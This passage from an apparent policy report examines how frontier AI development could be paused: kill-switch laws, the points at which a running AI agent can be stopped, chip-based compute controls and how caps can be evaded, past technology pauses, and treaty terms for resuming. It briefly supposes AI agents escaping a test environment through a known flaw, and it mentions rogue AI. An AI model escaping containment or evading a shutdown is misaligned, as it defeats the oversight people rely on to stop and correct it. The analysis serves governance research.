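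### What carries over to a halt in development

Neither company had to stop training, but some of what happened would also apply to an order to stop. A developer can obey within hours when the model runs on servers it controls. A poorly aimed order also stops much more than officials intend. The directive was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar the researchers needed to fix the flaw. An order to halt training would probably do similar damage unless it exempted safety work.

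Checking whether companies had obeyed would be much harder. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone, but outsiders cannot see whether a company has stopped a training run. To check that, they would need inspectors, computing records or controls in the chips.

### What existing law requires

Few countries have prepared for any of this in law. Perez, a law professor, examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Perez looked in them for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build systems that people can halt.

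Only seven of the forty contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds. They are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI content. None fully sets out when operation may resume, or how to coordinate a stop and what records to preserve.

Some of the seven are much narrower than they sound. The Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels. The older Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but it puts no particular agency in charge. Vietnam divides responsibility most clearly. Developers must respond to a serious incident, and the state can order a suspension if necessary. The only binding provision that covers general-purpose models is the EU's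 power over market access, which does not extend to training runs.

The proportion matters less than these gaps, because it depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the 40 are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the proportion seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or company commitments, which are seldom legally binding. Perez also leaves out laws about particular activities, such as driving, and does not claim to cover every country.

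Even a clear legal power might not stop an AI agent, because the agent depends on several things that different firms control. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. If a customer shuts down the program, somebody can start it again elsewhere. No law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

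In a separate part of the study, Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and 1,213 incidents remained after screening. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it, the missing element was legal authority. For systems that acted with little supervision, it was usually the technical means (30 of 35 cases). Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. The database of reports also misses many successful stops, because harm that never happens rarely makes the news.

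### The AI Kill Switch Act

One bill in Congress would fill part of the gap. Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

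TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Secretary could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in related revenue and models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. In PolicyRisk's summary, the deaths-and-damage trigger applies only outside testing, so the Secretary could act on an accident like July's only if it qualified as a loss of control. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

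Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators.

But the bill sets no expiry date for an order or conditions for lifting it, and Perez points out that it covers incidents that have already happened, not imminent ones. The FRONTIER Act is better on these points because its orders would expire and could halt development before any harm occurred. The two bills would complement each other fairly well, since a power to order a shutdown is of little use unless someone has built the means to carry it out.

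Neither is law. The Kill Switch Act went to a House subcommittee, and the latest cosponsor that PolicyRisk lists joined on 19 October. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Building the stop into the chips

A stop would depend less on a developer's honesty if the hardware enforced it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Controls built into chips would limit what the chips can do. Registries and customer checks would show who has the chips, which matters most for agreements between countries. Laws would set the limits and could restrict how many chips manufacturers make or export.

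Each control needs a rule, a way to enforce it and a way to check afterwards that people complied. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for fraud. In September 2025, they estimated how soon the technical controls could be ready.

| Control | How it works | Research still needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
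| Sealed supervisor processor | A second processor watches the AI chip and enforces limits, such as a cap on operations | Several years | Not yet available |
| Offline licensing | The chip stops or slows after a set number of operations until its owner gets a new licence | Up to a year | Skilled attackers could alter the firmware or forge a licence |
| Fixed sets | Limits on connections keep large numbers of chips from working together | Under a year | Developers are getting better at training across weakly connected chips |
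| Model locking | The chip encrypts the weights, so the model runs only where an overseer allows | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

Offline licensing looks the most useful in the near term. The chips stop by default unless somebody renews their permission, so a regulator's delay would not let a dangerous run continue. But a simple licence that only counts operations cannot distinguish training a new model from serving customers with an old one, so refusing to renew it would stop both. Developers could also split a large run into smaller pieces that each stay under a limit, so inspectors would have to add up the compute used across different machines and sites.

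### How a fixed cap leaks

Even if everyone obeys a cap on training compute, it becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers under a cap of 10^26 operations could train a model after one year that would have needed 6 × 10^26 when the cap was set, and after two years one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27.

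The next table shows how much depends on whether a pause slows this progress. The lower rates are invented.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 cap admits after two years, in today's terms | Cap needed by then to keep out the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

Lowering the cap keeps out the same models but makes inspection harder. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about 32 days to reach 2.8 × 10^24. A cluster that small is far easier to hide than one with a hundred thousand chips.

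There are good reasons to expect a cap on training to slow research into more efficient methods somewhat. Researchers test new methods by training models, and some methods prove their worth only at a scale the cap would rule out. A ban on publishing related research would slow the spread of any methods they found. But a cap would also make efficiency the main way to improve a model, so companies would put their best people on it, and those people could still use existing AI models to help.

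A limit on the size of each training run lets companies run any number of small experiments. A limit on all the compute a company spends on capabilities research, like the 15% cap proposed as a way of pacing development, would also cut those experiments and should slow algorithmic progress more. How much more is uncertain, because no government has yet capped frontier training.

Regulators therefore need the power to lower a cap quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel reduce it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

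### Unused hardware after a pause

The capacity for later progress can also build up during a stop. If companies keep buying chips while they cannot train frontier models, they may resume with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. People call this a hardware overhang.

If all frontier training halted for two years while the number of chips doubled each year, companies would end up with four times as much hardware. If algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the largest possible training run would be about nine times as powerful as before the pause. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would be 144 times as powerful. The first new model might then skip several intermediate levels at which people would otherwise have had a chance to notice problems.

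This is a good objection to a pause that ends suddenly, but the jump could be much smaller than these figures suggest. Companies would have less reason to buy chips for training if they did not know when they could use them. They might still buy chips to serve paying customers, but they would have to divert those chips from customers to train with them. Limits on chip production would reduce the stockpile further, though they would also make existing AI services more expensive.

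A regulator could instead lift the restrictions gradually, starting with a low compute cap and raising it as developers met the conditions for resuming. That would restore the intermediate steps, but the pause would last well beyond its official end, and any estimate of its downsides should include that extra time.

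## What regulators built during past pauses

Waiting for rules makes sense only if the wait is likely to produce them. In the earlier worked example, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a two-year pause was worthwhile only if it had at least a 61% chance of producing good rules. No government has stopped frontier AI development in order to write rules, so the evidence on that chance has to come from pauses in other technologies. Six of the seven pauses in the table have ended, and the seventh was still in force in July 2026.

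| Pause | Who stopped what | Length | How it ended | Rules or bodies produced | Did they work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists deferred two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | 7 months | The scientists voted to resume | Interim US rules at once; full guidelines in July 1976 | Yes |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | US government stopped funding work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | 38 months | The government issued a review framework | Department-level review of risky proposals | Weakly |
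| Gain-of-function funding, from May 2025 | US government stopped funding a broader range of such work | More than 14 months | Still in force when the new policy came out in July 2026 | Policy in July 2026, with deadlines from October 2026 to January 2027 for a review body and guidance | Too early to judge |
| Genetically modified crops, 1998–2004 | EU governments blocked new approvals | About 5½ years | The European Commission approved a maize for import | New approval, labelling and tracing laws; a food safety agency | For imports, mostly; for farming, hardly |
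| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | US Interior Department halted drilling | 4½ months, or 9 in practice | The department lifted the halt early | Two safety rules; a regulator split up by 2011 | Probably |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Aviation regulators grounded the aircraft | 20 months in the US | The US regulator approved a repair | Redesigned software and new training; a law soon afterwards | For the known fault |
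| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed | None; a partial treaty in 1963 | No rules to judge |

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could join genes from different species and put the resulting recombinant DNA into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might end up carrying genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. When it called for the pause, the committee also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory body and proposed an international meeting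 early the next year.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how a panel of lawyers spent the last evening warning them about lawsuits and government regulation, which made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves. The next morning they agreed overwhelmingly that recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause. NIH's new advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

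The full guidelines took another 16 months. They matched each class of experiment to two kinds of containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria, and at the middle level only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. By this account, every laboratory observed the original pause and Congress never had to pass a law, because NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money.

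The guidelines also lasted. NIH loosened them substantially at the end of 1978, after experience suggested that the dangers were small. It did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) put forward a policy covering all biological hazards.

But the pause did not settle the public argument. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalls about five more years of hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. An activist group, Science for the People, had asked the conference to continue the pause until the public had a say, but the scientists never formally discussed the request. The experiments they had put off were also the ones most likely to show how dangerous the work was, a problem that opponents of an AI pause raise too. The scientists chose to resume under strict containment and relax it as results came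 in.

AI regulators could copy that approach, but they would find it harder to enforce. Frontier developers rely on private money, so no single funder can make them comply. Biologists also had commercial interests, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, but far less money was at stake than in AI today. Biologists could also measure how well a weakened bacterium survived, whereas nobody has an equally good test of whether a capable model would stay contained.

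### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger traits. It can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding projects likely to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects, though officials later exempted ten.

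The funding pause ended in December 2017, on the day the health department issued a framework for reviewing proposals to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Three years of deliberation had produced a modest result. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said he did not see the framework as "a particularly significant change". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long warned about such experiments, called it a small step forward but wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded research as well.

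The framework told agencies to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to create or involve these pathogens. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this wording "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects in seven and a half years. Researchers changed three of them, and the fourth got no funding, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The low number might mean that dangerous proposals are rare or that agencies missed some, and the vague test makes it hard to tell which. As of December 2025, the health department had still not acted on GAO's 2023 recommendations.

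President Trump ordered a second pause on 5 May 2025. It was to last until the government had a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials had already written a new policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May. The order gave them 120 days to revise or replace it. They missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and finished on 20 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

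The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review bodies. The last of the main deadlines is in mid-January 2027. If officials take until then, the pause will have lasted about 20 months, five times as long as the order allowed for writing the policy.

The second pause also stopped more research. NIH told grant holders in June 2025 that it would not accept requests for exceptions. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

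The new policy is stronger than the 2017 framework in some ways. A single independent body will review borderline proposals, and it may audit up to a quarter of cases where researchers declare their work not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the ban depends on whether research could have "significant negative societal consequences", and some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that this vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

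These two pauses are a discouraging precedent for AI, because officials had years to define dangerous research and still struggled to do it. If frontier development were paused, regulators would similarly have to write the missing standard for how much risk is too much. Neither pause covered privately funded work, and officials acknowledge in the 2026 policy that stopping all of it would take a new law. That limit matters for AI because nearly all the important work is private.

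### Genetically modified crops

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998. No law required the pause, but member governments withheld their support for approvals. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling these products and tracing them through the food supply.

The EU met that condition. It passed a new law on releasing modified organisms in 2001, created the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, and passed rules on approval, labelling and tracing in 2003. In May 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet maize for import. Of the pauses in the table, this one produced the most complete regime before it ended, but it lasted the longest.

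The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had maintained a general, undeclared moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 that unduly delayed its handling of applications. It also ruled against bans in six member states because they did not rest on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether genetically modified food was safe, and it left the EU free to require approval. Approvals had resumed before the ruling, so it did not shorten the pause.

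The new system has approved many crops for import, but European farmers still grow very few. Since 2015 a member state has been able to opt out of growing an approved crop, and more than half have done so. Better rules evidently did not remove the underlying opposition. Critics who fear that an AI pause might never really end can fairly cite this case. The case also suggests that a government is on firmer legal ground if it announces a pause and gives reasons than if it leaves applications unanswered. However, the trade rules for AI services differ from those for crops.

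### Drilling and the 737 MAX

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department halted drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. A federal judge blocked the order in June because the department had not justified such a broad ban. The department issued a new order in July with a fuller explanation. It lifted the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early, after announcing new rules on well design and on how companies manage safety.

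Companies could not resume drilling until they had shown that they could contain another blowout, so the industry built containment equipment. The department issued the first new permit for a well of this kind at the end of February 2011.

The old regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had sold drilling leases and collected royalties as well as policing safety. The Interior Department ordered its break-up in May 2010 but did not complete it until October 2011, long after drilling had resumed. Detailed new rules for blowout preventers, the equipment that had failed to seal the Deepwater Horizon well, took until 2016. American waters have had no comparable blowout since, but such accidents are rare, so this is only modest evidence that the reforms worked.

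The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. Investigators soon traced both crashes to flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing made the software compare two sensors and limited its power, and pilots had to train in simulators. About six weeks after the grounding ended, a new law gave the FAA more control over Boeing employees who check aircraft on its behalf.

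The repair appears to have worked, but it covered only the fault that had caused the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

These pauses were the easiest to end because a regulator already had the power to stop the activity, the public could see what had gone wrong, and engineers could test a repair. An AI regulator might be able to do the same after a specific failure, such as agents escaping from a test environment through a known flaw. It could keep that kind of experiment on hold until the developer had fixed the flaw and an independent tester had tried to break the repair. The regulator still would not know whether more capable models were safe in general.

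### Nuclear tests

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later. All three were negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. That summer, experts from both sides had proposed a network of about 170 land-based monitoring posts, but American scientists then found that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than they had thought. The governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

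No treaty required the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to stop nuclear testing while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion ever, and it had clearly prepared for them while the talks continued.

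In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they still disagreed about inspections. The earlier talks may have helped, but the agreement took two more years and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. Of the seven cases, this is the most relevant to a pause shared by rival countries, and the least encouraging. A training run makes no tremor that a distant station could detect, and a country could prepare to resume by stockpiling chips or improving its algorithms.

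### What made a pause productive

The next table compares the seven pauses, and a possible pause on frontier AI, on five things that might explain the results.

| Pause | Named end condition | Existing regulator | Few actors | Known fault | Pressure to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, with a meeting date | NIH, through funding | Small field | No | Strong |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Finish a review | Yes, through funding | Yes | No | Weak |
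| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, through funding | Fairly few | No | Weak |
| Modified crops | Yes, no deadline | Weak at EU level | Few companies, 15 governments | No | Mostly foreign |
| Deepwater drilling | Yes, with a date | Yes, but discredited | Dozens of companies | Largely | Strong |
| 737 MAX | Yes, an approved repair | Yes | One manufacturer | Yes | Strong |
| Nuclear tests | No agreed condition | No | Three | No | Strong, from the military |
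| Frontier AI | Depends on the order | Partial in the EU, weak elsewhere | Few at the frontier | No | Very strong |

The nuclear moratorium had only three actors, so having few actors was not enough. Naming a condition for ending a pause helped but did not guarantee speed. The 2025 pause had such a condition and a deadline, but the officials who missed the deadline lost nothing, and the scientists waiting for them had little political influence.

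Knowing what fault to fix sped regulators up more than anything else, because everyone could see what a solution would look like. But it also encouraged them to stop once they had fixed it. The break-up of the drilling regulator, the law on aircraft certification and the full DNA guidelines all came after the paused activities had resumed. So a short pause can produce interim rules, but regulators should expect to build much of the regime later.

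Pressure to restart had opposite effects in different cases. Biologists, oil companies and Boeing all wanted to get back to work, and most of them had to meet someone else's conditions first. Their impatience helped get the rules or repairs finished. The Soviet Union could restart whenever it liked, so its impatience ended the pause. AI companies would be extremely keen to resume, which could speed up the writing of a standard if a regulator controlled the restart, but would probably end a voluntary pause.

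#### How much weight the cases can bear

Three of the six finished pauses (recombinant DNA, drilling and the 737 MAX) produced useful rules or repairs within two years. That 50% success rate is somewhat below the 61% needed in the worked example at a 10% risk, but well above the 16% needed at a 30% risk. Even if these six were a random sample of all possible pauses, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

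The sample is also biased toward famous, well-documented cases, because pauses that people quietly abandoned are much harder to find. Other collections of precedents have the same problem. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising range of technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many had thought them inevitable, but anyone who looks for examples of restraint will find some. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of case studies by someone who had taken part in AI protests, treats it as unclear whether history offers any relevant analogue for restraining AI.

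The comparison people choose can also determine their conclusion. Researchers at RAND, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, noted that people already use such comparisons to justify the forms of AI governance they prefer. Someone who thinks of AI as an aircraft will expect a regulator to find the fault and fix it, while someone who thinks of it as a weapon will expect rivals to cheat.

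### Rules written without a pause

Governments have also written AI regulation while development continued. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, 41 months after the 2023 open letter. California, New York and Illinois also passed frontier AI laws in those 41 months. The first gain-of-function pause lasted almost as long and produced a framework that led to four referrals. So some progress is possible without a pause, and the years after 2023 produced more law than most of the pauses did.

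evhub (October 2023) argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that companies should promise to stop at specified levels of capability and that governments could then turn those promises into law. A commenter, aaguirre, replied that there was already "huge activity" on standards and governance, but that these efforts were now "racing the un-paused technology". The commenter still wanted a pause that would last until developers had shown outsiders that going further was safe.

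Both have proved partly right. The three states made companies' safety frameworks compulsory, much as evhub, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, had hoped. But they let the companies decide what the frameworks contain, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed gaps in the rules, which had not kept up with the technology.

A pause in 2023 might not have closed these gaps. Officials could have spent it arguing about which models were dangerous, as they did over viruses. They might instead have agreed on interim rules within months, as the biologists did, but the biologists had a funder who could enforce the rules the next day. No American agency had that kind of power over AI developers in 2023, and Congress would have had to create one before a pause could end the way the biologists' did.

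## Setting the conditions for resuming development

The biologists who deferred some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 planned from the start to meet within months and discuss what to do next. Most proposals for pausing AI include no such plan. Without one, a pause could end because politicians lose patience, even if nobody has made AI safer, or last for decades because nobody has agreed what would count as safe enough.

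Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, accepts that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it specified none of the three. *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, by Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, calls a pause without exit criteria "merely a deferral". It asks what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify it. Scientific American also found Anthropic "short on specifics". However, Anthropic was mainly proposing to develop the means of pausing, and it promised to hold discussions about the rest.

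### Finke's four criteria

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that NATO's members and China agree to cap the compute used to train any one model, and asks when they should raise the cap. A relaxation condition is one whose fulfilment loosens the limits. If it ends them for good, it is also a termination condition. Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

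- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when interested parties work hard to satisfy it or block it.
- **Verifiability:** whether all the signatories can tell, from evidence they trust, that someone has met it.
- **Sovereignty:** how free each state remains to change its mind and leave.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

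Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. If development is set to resume on a fixed date, nobody can dispute that the date has arrived, but the date has nothing to do with safety. Finke tentatively ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it.

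| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
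| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but Finke says how to measure it is an open problem.

The high verifiability score for an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke admits that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused a particular harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. One database recorded 370 incidents for 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so meeting this condition would depend heavily on how such people behaved. A few years without incidents under restrictions would also be poor evidence that development would be safe without them.

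A global AI project would replace competing companies with one cautious developer, which would remove much of the pressure to race. But if development could resume only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### How treaties end

Finke looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria that would end the treaty entirely once its members had met them. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early, which differs from terminating the treaty. *Terminating Treaties* (2012), a chapter on treaty law, explains that an agreement among many states terminates only when it ceases to exist for all of them.

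| Treaty | Planned length | How a state can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, after extraordinary events | Still in force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Notice, after extraordinary events | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
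| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, after extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days' notice, after extraordinary events | Still in force |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

The test ban's exit clause (Hansard, 1963) is nearly identical to the one written 30 years later for the Chemical Weapons Convention (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Under both, a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because each state judges this for itself, the clause probably deters departures mainly by making them embarrassing.

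A fixed term can create uncertainty about what happens when it ends. As the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years came to an end, some governments claimed that it would expire automatically. Graham disputes this reading in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*. An AI agreement should therefore state plainly what happens at the end of its term if its members cannot agree.

### Finke's five-year agreement

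Finke recommends an initial agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the signatories would have to accept them. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

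Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what to restrict. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is advancing much faster than ozone depletion did, so Finke would impose limits immediately and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later.

This division of labour is sensible, but the default is risky. Read literally, the plan lets the limits lapse if the signatories can't agree on either conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume development could simply refuse to agree to both. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also spend the five years preparing to advance rapidly once it did, a danger Finke recognises in any fixed time limit. The new organisation might also be late, as American officials were with their new rules on virus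 research.

#### Where the four months come from

Finke derived the notice period for withdrawal from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre was 12 months, and the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four. Finke chose the shorter figure, which is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

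The calculation assumes that the signatories cannot detect the country acquiring chips, and that the cap is high enough that a violator would need a very large building. A much lower cap would undermine the calculation, because a violator could train at the limit with a small cluster in an existing data centre.

People who want withdrawal to be difficult prefer a longer notice period. *Article XV* of a draft treaty connected with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires 12 months' notice. It also requires the departing state to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. This certification requirement removes most of the reason to leave. It would make the treaty safer if everyone joined, but might stop some governments from joining. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

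### Conditions that others propose

The best-known conditions for resuming development come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It would lift a ban on superintelligence only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and there was "strong public buy-in". It does not define either condition.

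The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty to stop the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency could approve individual training runs if their safety could be guaranteed. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the group would want the ban to be permanent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the longest list of conditions for resuming development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that a halt might need to last decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because alignment is probably hard and becoming confident in a solution is even harder.

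| Proposal | What would have to be true | Who would judge | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Not stated | The prohibition stays |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency | The ban is permanent |
| Scher and colleagues | Perhaps years of success in alignment research, consensus on its methods, strong controls on misuse and a monitored global project | A council led by the United States and China | The halt continues, if governments can maintain it |
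| Finke | Conditions that a new body proposes within five years | The signatories | The agreement ends or gets a two-year extension |

Under the proposal in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, government AI safety institutes would instead decide when the risks had become unacceptable and a pause should begin. The same institutes could presumably decide when the pause should end, though they would then be judging their own earlier decision.

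Most of these proposals depend on experts agreeing, on a model passing some test, or on somebody showing that a system is safe.

### Expert consensus

A usable version of this condition needs a named group, a precise question and a required majority. For example, nine in ten members of an international panel might have to estimate that the next increase in the cap has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Finke considers asking a council to compare the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments may weigh the risks differently or be more or less cautious overall than the council, and they would resent being overruled. Finke's alternative is for governments to list specific technical problems in advance and let the council judge only whether researchers have solved them.

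Whoever appoints the panel can influence the result. If lifting the limits takes ten votes out of 15 and eight members are already in favour, a government needs to replace only two of the others. Companies could offer panel members jobs or research money. People who want a permanent ban could appoint members who would never vote yes. Fixing members' terms, publishing the reasons for their votes and having several rival governments appoint them would all help.

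Experts are currently far from consensus. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, although views may converge as the risks become clearer.

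Elmore, a campaigner for PauseAI, argues that a legitimate consensus could form only during a pause. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the industry or depend on it, and by the time outside academics publish peer-reviewed work, the models they studied are often at least a year old. A pause would let these academics catch up on existing models. But the panel would have to decide about more capable models that nobody had been allowed to build, so part of its judgement would still be a forecast.

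### A set adversarial test

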